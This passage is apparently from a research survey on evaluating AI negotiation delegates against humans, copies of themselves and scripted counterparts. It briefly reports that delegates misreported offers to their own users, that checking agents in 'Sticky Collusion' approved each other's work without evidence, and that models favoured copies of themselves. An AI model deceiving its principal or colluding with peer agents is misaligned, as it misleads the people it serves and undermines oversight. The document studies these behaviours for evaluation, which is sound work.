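Liang and Xu tested something similar by telling a delegate that its principal was more or less patient than the principal really was. When delay cost sellers 30% per round, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt put the cost at 10%. That fits the theory, in which the more patient side gets a larger share. The buyers' results fit the theory less well. When delay cost buyers 10% per round, five models did better if the prompt described them as less patient, and GPT-4o-mini gained an average of 278 on surpluses that averaged about 1,561. Depending on the model, these gains came from more agreements, better terms or quicker deals.

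These gains are probably overstated. Liang and Xu compared the honest setting with the best of three settings that included it, so the difference could never be negative. Each setting also had only 15 runs per condition. Their statistical tests confirm that the setting affects the result, but not that the same setting would come out best again. They also describe prompted patience as the strongest influence on how the sides divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation that their main factors explained. Those factors explained only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounted for about 14% of the total.

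Both delegates also saw both sides' figures, so the counterpart had no reason to doubt the false figure. In a real negotiation, the seller's delegate might not know about the buyer's instructions, or might suspect that the buyer would change them after a refusal. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, the AI systems themselves must decide what to commit to and how much to learn about each other's commitments first.

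Commitment may make a delegate fairer rather than tougher. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, and suggests that committing in advance kept them from reacting emotionally during the game. A principal may also accept a delegate with different values because it is more capable, as *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues. In that case the delegate's skill outweighs the harm from the difference in values, whereas in strategic delegation the difference itself produces the gain.

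## Comparing AI delegates with human negotiators

A principal deciding whether to use an AI delegate may care less about how its result compares with an equilibrium than with what a human negotiator would have got. Researchers have compared AI and human negotiators in several ways, which measure different things and are easy to confuse.

| Comparison | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
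| A human and a delegate each take the same seat, against the same counterpart | One negotiator | Whether the principal would do better to send a person |
| Two humans and two delegates negotiate the same case | Both negotiators | Whether AI pairs lose more or less joint surplus than human pairs |
| A human negotiates once for himself and once for somebody else | Whose money is at stake | What a principal loses because its negotiator has different interests |

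In the delivery example, the two delegates agreed on slow delivery at 85, which gained the buyer 15. Suppose a human buyer would have got fast delivery at 110 from the seller's delegate, a gain of 20, and at 100 from a human seller, a gain of 30. The buyer gained 15 less than with two human negotiators, but replacing only the buyer's delegate with a person would have recovered just 5 of that. The other 10 depends on who negotiates for the seller, which the buyer can't choose.

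### Business-school students and frontier models

*PieArena* compares AI pairs with human pairs on a case from an MBA negotiation course. The case is a job offer with several terms that matter differently to the two sides. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated it at the end of their course, and each model negotiated it 20 times with a copy of itself. The researchers also tested the models with a scaffold, a set of extra steps in which the model tracks what the other side seems to want and plans its next move. The table gives the average joint surplus on the benchmark's normalised scale:

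| Negotiators | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 0.874 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse. The samples are small, so a model that isn't significantly different from the students may still be somewhat better or worse. The researchers also included only models that had already shown they could complete this same case.

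Students also negotiated directly against GPT-5. When they negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 deals. The students were always the sellers, so if the case favours buyers, that would explain part of the gap. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students played both roles and had just been coached on this type of case. They took an average of 53.8% of the surplus over 40 deals, which is not significantly different from half. They did this negotiation at home as a final assignment, so some may have had help. Both figures exclude failed negotiations.

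A match between a person and an AI doesn't show how a delegate would have done in the person's role. To find out, an evaluator would need to have an AI seller bargain over the property with the same GPT-5 buyer. If the AI seller also got 39.7%, a principal with a property to sell would gain nothing by choosing it over a student, even though GPT-5 had beaten the students as the buyer. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and newer models might do better in either role.

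### Equal totals from different bargaining

Two pairs can create the same joint surplus while bargaining in very different ways. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips online in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, each blue chip the first traded to the second added $0.70 to their joint surplus. The players took turns proposing trades, nine per game, and couldn't talk.

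The researchers then had AI groups replay all 144 games from the same starting positions. Some groups ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Others consisted of a program written for this game, which estimated the other players' values from their responses and proposed whatever trade promised it the largest expected gain. The table shows the results with three colours of chip:

| Players | Share of the largest possible joint surplus | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested (median, accepted trades) |
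|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 59% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Purpose-built program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o matched the humans in total, but as a proposer it kept only about a third as much from each accepted trade. In a group of three copies, every player both makes and receives such generous offers, so the generosity largely cancels out. It would probably have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage against the purpose-built program, but the experiment can't show this because Qian and colleagues never mixed humans, models and programs in one group. An evaluator who saw only the totals could conclude that GPT-4o was a fair substitute for a person, and a principal who then sent it to bargain with a tougher counterpart might lose a lot.

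*LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that the people adapted to the situation, while the models took positions at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement regardless of their bargaining power.

How a delegate compares with humans also depends on the software around its model. Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash in the chip game, and it did worse than people, mostly proposing one-for-one trades. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) later reported that groups of delegates built on the same model, but with more elaborate prompting, beat human groups at the game.

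Zhu, Thain and colleagues also came closer to comparing a human and a delegate in the same negotiating role. They gave 243 people three games each, with a different form of AI help in each. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own moves, and a delegate acted for the player. On every turn, players could use the help or act by themselves. Only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total surplus. In every version, the AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own, but people often changed or ignored the AI's proposals when they had the advisor or the coach. Even so, 44% of participants liked the advisor best, while 19% preferred the delegate.

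This is good evidence that the delegates reduced joint loss, but weaker evidence that they served the people who used them. The evidence for individual gains was only suggestive. Players who didn't delegate also gained 21.6% more surplus when others in the group used a delegate. All three players had access to the same form of help, so a player's counterparts often changed along with the player's own negotiator. A cleaner test would randomly assign the seat to the principal or the delegate and keep the counterpart the same.

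### The person who writes the instructions

A delegate's result also depends on the person who instructs it. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which more than 250 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came mostly from the instructions. Each negotiated with all the others over the sale of a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer, for a total of more than 180,000 negotiations.

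Another language model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Negotiators with warm instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job cases, where the two sides could create value by trading one term for another, they also earned more for their own side on average. This advantage came from closing more deals, because in the negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned less than colder negotiators. Those with more dominant instructions earned more in these negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other negotiators walked away from it so often that it struggled to win much.

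More deals help the principal only if they are better than the alternative, and more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's agreements in Liang and Xu's experiments were individually irrational. The competition also awarded points for the impression a negotiator left on its counterpart, so its overall winner wouldn't necessarily earn a principal the most.

The competition shows that some lessons from human bargaining carry over to AI, but not whether AI bargains better than people do. An early version of the paper mentions data that could help answer that question, from 1,550 negotiations between 259 people and the same AI counterparts that the competition's AI entries had faced. Vaccaro and colleagues used these data mainly to check that the AI counterparts' ratings of a negotiation resembled human ones, and found a moderate correlation of 0.54.

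The experiment in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) included both negotiations between AI delegates and negotiations directly between people, all over the same used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. For the AI negotiations, participants wrote instructions for both a buyer's and a seller's delegate, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked.

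Results varied at least as much among delegates built on the same model as among human pairs. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, although the delegates had no information about those characteristics. The wording of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference, whereas in Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The two findings are compatible, because hundreds of people writing their own instructions probably produce a wider range than one research team does.

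Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct a delegate well "machine fluency". A delegate that bargains as well as a human when researchers write its instructions may do much worse for a principal who writes their own. For someone deciding whether to delegate, the most useful comparison is between the result they get by negotiating themselves and the result a delegate gets using their instructions.

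### Why matching humans isn't enough

People often miss joint gains, as they did in the lose-lose agreements that Thompson and Hrebec reviewed. Suppose an employer and a candidate both want the job to be in Chicago, but each assumes that the other wants Boston. The candidate offers Boston as a concession, the employer accepts it in return for a higher salary, and both have given up the city they preferred. AI delegates made the same mistake in most of the deals in Li and colleagues' study. Comparing delegates with people conceals the losses caused by weaknesses they share.

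In the delivery example, if two people would also have settled on slow delivery at 85, the delegates' shortfall against the human reference is zero, but the principals have still lost 20 between them.

Even after a full course in negotiation, the students in PieArena created less joint surplus than two copies of GPT-5. The online traders in Qian and colleagues' experiment got only 59% of the possible surplus, although some of the rest was unattainable because no bargaining rules can guarantee the full amount when values are private. "Human level" can therefore mean very different things depending on which humans took part and what they were negotiating.

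People also follow norms of fairness that may not suit their principal. In the chip game, people typically traded equal numbers of chips, even though they were anonymous and had little reason to protect a reputation. This norm doesn't reliably serve even a principal who wants a fair deal, because equal numbers rarely bring equal gains. Suppose one player values red chips at $0.20 and blue at $0.90, while the other values red at $0.60 and blue at $0.50. If the first player trades five red chips for five blue, that player gains $3.50 and the other gains $0.50.

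Experiments also give people weaker reasons to bargain hard than real deals do. Imas and colleagues paid the writers a bonus equal to the average of their surpluses as buyer and seller, divided by 1,000, so saving another $100 as the buyer earned a writer five cents. Qian and colleagues let participants keep everything they gained in one of their two games, chosen at random, so an extra dollar was worth 50 cents on average. This incentive was stronger, but the sums were still small. An AI that outperforms people under these conditions may not outperform someone buying a car with their own savings.

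A human baseline is still useful for deciding whether to delegate. A delegate that does slightly worse than a person may be worth using if it saves a day of haggling. But a comparison with humans can't show how much more the principal could have got from a better delegate.

### Whose money is at stake

*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares homes that American estate agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. Agents know the market equally well in both cases, so their skill is roughly constant, but who receives the money changes. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the sale price earns only $150 from getting a client another $10,000, and may have to wait weeks for it. An agent selling their own home keeps nearly all of the $10,000.

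Real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable client homes, or about $11,000 on a $300,000 home, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Some of the price difference may have other causes, such as agents keeping their homes in better condition or finding it easier to wait for a buyer. Even so, comparing agents' own sales with their clients' sales can reveal a loss that comparing agents with each other would miss if they all sold clients' homes a little too cheaply.

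Estate agents can be tested by comparing how they sell their own houses with how they sell their clients', but an AI delegate has no house of its own. The simplest substitute is to run the same negotiation twice, changing one sentence in the prompt so that the money belongs to the delegate in one version and to a client in the other. A worse result for the client would show that the delegate bargains less hard when it believes it represents somebody else. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of loyalty than it would be for an estate agent, because the delegate has nothing to gain in either version.

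Another substitute is to vary whether the principal takes part. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight models on seven negotiation games, with the same model on both sides. In one version, both delegates got their principals' preferences in the prompt, as in most benchmarks. In the other, one delegate could consult its user, played by another language model, who had to approve the deal.

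The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but the gain varied widely. Among the three games about the price of a single item, it was 35.8% in one, 12.4% for a bicycle and 1.4% for a used car. It was close to zero in two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. A better price for one side reduces the other side's surplus, so much of the gain was probably a transfer from the counterpart.

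The gain also seems to have come from what the user told the delegate. It disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part only at the start. This differs from the case of an estate agent selling their own home, who tries harder but knows no more than when selling a client's. It also makes some comparisons with humans unfair to the delegate, because people bargaining for themselves can reconsider what they want at any point, while a delegate with a fixed prompt can't ask the user.

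Even a passive user changed how the delegates behaved. Delegates misled or improperly pressured their counterparts about twice as often when a user was present. They also treated their own users this way in 14.3% of games, for instance by misreporting an offer. This behaviour continued when the user sent only neutral messages, and it was not correlated with how much the delegate earned.

Neither experiment gives the delegate a stake of its own. Its training reward is the closest equivalent to an estate agent's commission. If that reward favoured reaching agreement, the delegate may settle too early, much as an estate agent does when holding out would earn them little. An evaluator could train two copies of a model, one rewarded for closing deals and the other for its principal's surplus, and compare their results. But training for surplus also teaches a model to bargain, so the copies would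 differ in skill as well as incentive.

The company that provides the delegate does have money at stake, which allows a comparison much closer to Levitt and Syverson's. Suppose a marketplace sells its own stock as well as its customers' goods, and uses the same model and instructions for both. If its own goods fetch higher prices than customers' identical goods, the customers are losing money for a reason other than the delegate's skill. The evaluator would need to check that the company and its customers briefed the delegate equally well and could wait equally long for a buyer. If the company writes better instructions for its own sales, that difference could be part of the harm.

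## Changing the negotiating partner

An evaluator can measure how much a result depends on the counterpart by changing only the counterpart and keeping the delegate, its role and the case the same. The resulting change is the partner effect. If two delegates lose surplus by going easy on each other, either one should lose less when it faces a different counterpart. But a new counterpart also brings different skill, pressure and information, so a partner effect doesn't by itself show that the original two were going easy on each other.

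### Choosing the counterparts

Suppose an evaluator suspects that model A settles too easily for slow delivery when it represents both the buyer and the seller. Model A keeps the buyer's seat, and the evaluator changes the seller's delegate:

| Seller's delegate | Reason to include it | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of A | It is the pairing under suspicion | Copies may overlook the same trades |
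| Another provider's model | It shows whether the result is specific to copies | Skill and style |
| A model with orders to bargain hard | It shows whether A gives in to pressure | The deal rate and the information A receives |
| A script | It follows the same rules every time | It may ignore good arguments |
| A person | Many delegates will face people | Runs are slow and expensive, so there are few of them |

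*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) used a similar mix of opponents for rock-paper-scissors. Each of six language models played against itself, the other five models and two scripted bots.

The evaluator should also swap the roles, because one may have an advantage over the other. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models haggled over goods from Craigslist and Amazon, and the seller always named the first price. Sellers took 63% of the surplus on average, and 68% when OpenAI's o3 negotiated with itself, so an evaluator who tested o3 only as a buyer would underrate it.

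Comparisons between partners also have to use the same case. *PieArena* uses one job-offer case when the same model represents both sides and three other cases when different models negotiate with each other. Comparing the two sets of results would therefore confuse the effect of the partner with the effect of the case.

Even on the same case, a gap between a model's results against itself and against other models has several possible causes. In the game Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini. A model that plays both sides well is a difficult opponent for itself, so the lower win rate doesn't mean the werewolves went easy on their copies. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), an early benchmark, gives another reason to keep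 the two kinds of pairing separate: a different model's messages are probably less familiar to a delegate than its own.

### The pairing effect

The evaluator can separate these influences by running every model against every other model and against itself, in both roles. Each pairing's average result then has four parts:

result = average + delegate effect + counterpart effect + pairing effect

The delegate effect is how much a model raises or lowers results when it acts as the delegate, whoever it faces. The counterpart effect is the equivalent for the model on the other side. The pairing effect is the remaining difference specific to that combination of models. PieArena's ranking model has terms for each model's skill, for speaking first and for the role, but none for the pairing, so it treats any pairing effect as noise.

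Suppose two models, A and B, capture these shares of the largest possible joint surplus:

| | A as seller | B as seller |
|---|---|---|
| A as buyer | 70% | 88% |
| B as buyer | 86% | 90% |

With only two models, the simplest baseline is one pairing rather than the average. Two copies of B capture 90%. Replacing only the buyer with A lowers this by 2 points, and replacing only the seller lowers it by 4. If these effects added up, two copies of A would capture 84%. They capture 70%, and the 14-point difference is the effect of the pairing.

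These figures don't show whether copies of A work badly together or A and B work unusually well together. Starting from two copies of A, making B the seller adds 18 points and making B the buyer adds 16. That predicts 104% for two copies of B, again 14 points away from the real figure. Testing more models helps settle this. If A does as well as expected with four other models and badly only with itself, the self-pairing is the exception.

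Pairing effects are also hard to measure precisely, because each one combines four averages. If single results typically vary by 25 points around their average, 20 runs of each pairing give a standard error of about 11 points, so a 14-point effect could easily be chance. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 5 points. PieArena ran each combination of two different models only six times per case and role. Six runs may be enough to rank 13 models, but they are too few to detect a 14-point pairing effect.

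### A tournament with self-pairings

Bergemann and colleagues ran the full crossed design, in which all 25 combinations of buyer and seller negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and in the other 200 no price suited both. The models are now well out of date, but the design is still one of the best available.

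The published figures allow a prediction for each self-pairing. GPT-4.1 won 34.1% of the surplus on average as a buyer. Buyers who faced GPT-4.1 as the seller won 42.3%, and the average over all pairings was 37.1%. The prediction for a GPT-4.1 buyer facing a GPT-4.1 seller is therefore 34.1 + 42.3 − 37.1, or 39.3%. The table compares such predictions with the actual results in the 400 listings where a deal was possible:

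| Model on both sides | Buyer's share | Predicted | Deal rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 35.2% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 39.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | 48.4% | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.8% | 29.6% | about 89% | 87.4% |

For every model, the buyer's share is within 1.5 points of the share predicted from the two delegates' records, even when both delegates are copies of the same model.

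The deal rate is more relevant to joint loss, because when the parties negotiate only over price, joint loss comes only from failed negotiations. DeepSeek-V3's deal rate with itself was 4.4 points higher than predicted, which is probably too large a gap to be chance. But DeepSeek buyers' deal rates were also almost 5 points lower than predicted with o3 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two toughest sellers. It is more likely that DeepSeek buyers handle tough sellers badly than that they treat their copies specially. Either way, closing more worthwhile deals helps both principals.

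Gemini 2.5 Flash was soft toward every partner. As a buyer, it conceded the fastest and won a smaller share from each of the five sellers than any other buyer did. It also closed the fewest deals, so its concessions didn't lead to more agreements. This general softness appears as a large delegate effect. Its pairing effect was small because its results against its own copy were close to the prediction.

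These results are evidence against a large self-pairing effect in haggling over price. They provide little evidence about deals like slow delivery at 85, where the harm comes from terms that nobody proposed. Bergemann and colleagues also gave every model written advice on anchoring and pacing concessions, which may have suppressed any tendency to bargain leniently.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found that most models closed more deals with sellers from their own series than with sellers from another. The two Gemini models did so in all five markets and GPT-4o in four, while GPT-4o-mini was an exception. This looks like an effect of the pairing, because if Gemini sellers were simply easier to deal with, GPT-4o should have closed more deals with them too. Oh and colleagues suggest that models with similar training have compatible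 styles. This could help both principals by preventing deadlock, or hurt one of them by making its delegate settle early, and we can't tell which from the deal rate.

Pairing a model only with a copy of itself is even less informative. Liang and Xu found that the way copies divide the surplus varies by provider, but those differences depend on both how each model buys and how it sells.

### How skill alone can produce a pairing effect

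A pairing effect can appear even if neither delegate reacts to who the other is. Suppose a negotiation succeeds whenever at least one delegate spots that speed is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Delegate A spots this 50% of the time and delegate B 90%. Two copies of A both miss it in 25% of negotiations (0.5 × 0.5), so they succeed in 75%. A and B together succeed in 95%, and two copies of B in 99%.

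If the separate effects simply added up, the figure for two copies of A would be 91% (95 + 95 − 99). It is actually 75%, so the pairing effect is 16 points, more than in the first example. This happens because B usually makes up for A's oversights and a second copy of A does so less often, not because either delegate is lenient with the other.

The direction of the effect depends on how the delegates' skills combine. If the trade succeeds only when both delegates spot it, the same skills produce a pairing effect in the other direction:

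| | One delegate is enough | Both delegates must spot it |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 75% | 25% |
| A with B, in either order | 95% | 45% |
| B with B | 99% | 81% |
| Prediction for A with A | 91% | 9% |
| Pairing effect | −16 points | +16 points |

An evaluator who suspects the left-hand column can multiply failure rates instead of adding successes. Mixed pairs fail 5% of the time and copies of B fail 1% of the time, which predicts a failure rate of 5% × 5% ÷ 1%, or 25%, for copies of A. Copies of A do fail 25% of the time, so the pairing effect disappears. In the earlier example, the mixed pairs lost 12% and 14% of the surplus and the copies of B lost 10%. The same calculation predicts a loss of 16.8% for copies of A, but they lost 30%, so about 13 points would still need another explanation.

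One candidate is that copies overlook the same things. The 75% figure holds only if the two copies of A miss trades independently. If they always miss the same half, the second copy adds nothing and the success rate falls to 50%. There is good evidence that copies think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 30 copies of a model began building a game together, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects less uniformity in practice, because agents will have different backgrounds and instructions. A buyer's and a seller's delegate have different briefings, but they may still share the habit of discussing only the price.

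### What a hard bargainer changes

Replacing a delegate's copy with a model told to bargain hard changes too much at once to show whether the delegate goes easy on its copy. Suppose two copies of A always agree on slow delivery at 85, which gives the buyer a surplus of 5 and the seller 10. The evaluator then tells the seller's delegate to bargain hard. Half of the negotiations now fail, and the rest end in fast delivery at 115, which gives the buyer a surplus of 5 and the seller 30.

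Among closed deals, the joint surplus has risen from 15 to 35, and the buyer is no worse off. Averaged over all negotiations, the joint surplus has risen only to 17.5, and the buyer's surplus has halved to 2.5. An evaluator could report a large improvement, a small one or a loss, depending on the measure.

The improvement doesn't show that A had been holding back either. When a tough seller rejects 85, the buyer's delegate learns that slow delivery at that price is unacceptable and has a reason to propose other terms. A may be just as willing to look for other terms when it faces its copy, but the copy accepts 85, so A has no reason to.

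How much a hard line reduces the deal rate depends on who takes it. Oh and colleagues tested a method in which a program calculates the buyer's offers and the language model only puts them into words. They compared it with letting the model choose its own offers:

| Buyer's model | Deal rate, own offers | Deal rate, calculated offers | Buyer's surplus per attempt, own offers | Buyer's surplus per attempt, calculated offers |
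|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6% | 50.4% | $22.50 | $25.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 12.2% | $14.40 | $6.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 67.1% | $6.10 | $40.60 |

With GPT-5.1 as the buyer, the average price of a closed deal fell from about $279 to $185, but only half as many deals closed. The buyer gained slightly, and the seller lost both sales and margin. An evaluator who replaced an ordinary buyer with GPT-5.1 would therefore see the same seller's delegate perform far worse.

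Opening with a tough offer doesn't always lose deals. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 opened at three times its cost as a seller, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It still had the highest deal rate because it then made large concessions. As a buyer, o3 also put more pressure on its counterparts. In the 200 listings where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Against each of the other buyers, sellers made such mistakes in 0.4% of cases or fewer on average. Testing a delegate against a hard bargainer can therefore reveal a weakness unrelated to how the delegate treats its copy.

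A hostile partner can also make a cooperative model hostile. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in repeated games of this kind. The larger models always cooperated with each other and with copies of themselves, but every pairing with the smallest model, which usually defected, ended in mutual defection. The larger models' behaviour therefore depended on their partner, but in this game cooperation benefited both sides.

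Comparing partners of similar strength avoids much of this difficulty. As sellers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same average share of the surplus (57.7% and 57.6%) and nearly the same deal rate. A GPT-4.1 buyer won 38.9% of the surplus against a copy of itself and 41.2% against Flash. A Flash buyer won 29.8% against a copy of itself and 26.8% against GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 buyer did slightly worse against its copy and the Flash buyer did slightly better, so there is no sign of a general tendency to concede to copies.

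### Telling a delegate that it faces a copy

A delegate may behave differently because its counterpart is a copy of itself, or because it believes the counterpart is a copy. An evaluator can separate these two effects by telling the delegate different things about the same counterpart.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied what models were told about their opponent in a game about sharing. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player who contributed a point got back only 0.8, but the other player also got 0.8, so their combined score was highest when both contributed everything. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and gave others their own name as the opponent's. The second message was false, because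 GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3.

The false name raised average contributions in some cases and lowered them in others, by up to about 4 points out of 10. When GPT-4o was told it was playing against itself, it contributed 2.3 points less if both players had instructions to put the common good first, and 3.0 points more if both had instructions to maximise their own points.

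The size of the effect also depended on the procedure. Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without asking for reasoning or reminding the models each round who they were playing. The largest average change fell to 1.3 points. In another version with four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to put the common good first and contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies. With the same instructions in the first experiment, it had contributed slightly less.

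Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and went back to defecting at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

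The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0. If the other player copies the model's choice with probability b and otherwise defects, the model gets 3b on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above one third. A model that reasons like this could cooperate without caring what happens to its copy.

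Neither experiment involved bargaining, and in both games cooperation made the players better off together, so the results don't show that a delegate would give up its principal's money to a copy. They do show that a name or a score in the prompt can change behaviour, so evaluators should leave such information out unless they are testing its effect. Ideally, they would test the delegate against both a copy of itself and a different model, each with and without telling it that it faces a copy.

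Removing the name may not be enough. When Kundu and colleagues let models read each other's reasoning and judge the similarity for themselves, the models consistently rated one another as highly similar. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were pure noise. An evaluator could also pass on only the formal offers, which Bergemann and colleagues' software already records separately from messages. The delegates could still propose fast delivery but not explain why it matters, so this precaution could itself increase the joint loss.

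### Replacing a partner midway

Two delegates might also bargain properly at first and go easy on each other only after several friendly rounds. Comparing whole negotiations can't show when the change happened or what sustains it. To test this, an evaluator can save a negotiation partway through and resume it several times, changing one thing each time.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used this design with pairs of AI agents that checked each other's work and had begun to approve it without the evidence that their rules required. In a negotiation, the same changes would separate the following influences:

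| Change at the saved point | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| None | How much results vary by chance |
| A fresh copy replaces the counterpart | What the old counterpart remembered |
| A fresh copy of a different model replaces the counterpart | The counterpart's model, compared with the row above |
| Both delegates lose their memory | Everything that happened between them |
| Both lose only their messages or only their private notes | Where the habit is stored |

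Replacing one agent's partner and clearing both agents' memories can produce different results. In Cahyono's experiment, clearing both memories ended the improper approvals. When one agent instead got a new partner and approving was no longer rewarded, it often kept approving without evidence, although the new partner refused to. An evaluator who checked only whether both agents approved would have missed this habit. Likewise, if a buyer's delegate keeps making soft offers to a new seller, the earlier rounds may have taught it to concede, and the problem no longer depends on its original partner.

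Replacing the seller's delegate also removes information that the negotiation needs. The new delegate has no record of which prices the old one rejected, and it may reopen terms that the two sides had settled. The evaluator can give it a list of past offers without the surrounding conversation. Any change in the result is then more likely to come from losing the conversation than from losing facts about the deal.

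The design works only if fresh delegates behave differently from the pair under test. Cahyono also tried two market settings but couldn't use them, because fresh agents had no competitive behaviour to return to. If two new copies of A settle for slow delivery in their first exchange, they will do the same after their memory is cleared, and the evaluator will have to look for the cause in the model or its briefing.

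## Testing whether a delegate lacked information or skill

If two fresh delegates settle for slow delivery in their first exchange, they may not have known that speed is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, or they may have known and bargained badly. An evaluator can separate these explanations by giving a delegate the missing information and measuring how much its result improves. Anthropic attributed most of the loss in Project Swap to missing information, and this test would check such a conclusion directly. The test is easiest to run against a program, because the evaluator then knows the counterpart's private information and how it would have responded to a better offer.

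### The scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, which is built around such a program. A buyer and a seller bargain over a single price for up to ten rounds, with the delegate playing one side and the program the other. The program has three hidden traits, which together make up its "type": a reservation value, a degree of urgency, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

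Fixed formulas determine every move the program makes. It is more likely to accept when the offer is good for it, when a deal is urgent, or when the deadline is near. If it doesn't accept, it usually names a new price closer to its limit. GPT-5.2 then puts the move into words but can't change it.

For example, a seller program with a minimum price of 85 and a last offer of 115 lowers its offer by 26% of the difference, to about 107, when its urgency is average and its stance is neutral. If the buyer has just made a concession that the formula scores at 0.2, one version lowers its offer only to about 110, and a more reactive version only to about 113.

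The program comes in six versions, which Zhang and colleagues call families:

| Family | How it sets prices | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly by its hidden traits | Its stance |
| Taciturn | Mostly by its hidden traits | Nothing |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the delegate's recent offers | Its stance |
| Strategic | Reacts strongly to the delegate's recent offers | Nothing |
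| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with large random changes | A faint hint of its stance |
| Adversarial | Usually aggressive, and exploits concessions | Constant pressure |

Each of the 13 models negotiated in the same 1,800 scenarios, 300 with each family, and a deal was possible in 1,200 of them. In the first few rounds, the program's average prices were nearly the same against every model, so the differences in results came from the delegates.

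Among the models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, the share of the surplus they won ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao had the higher deal rate, at 99.9%. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, closed only 52% of the possible deals and won 19% of the surplus. A simple program that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer won 39% of the surplus.

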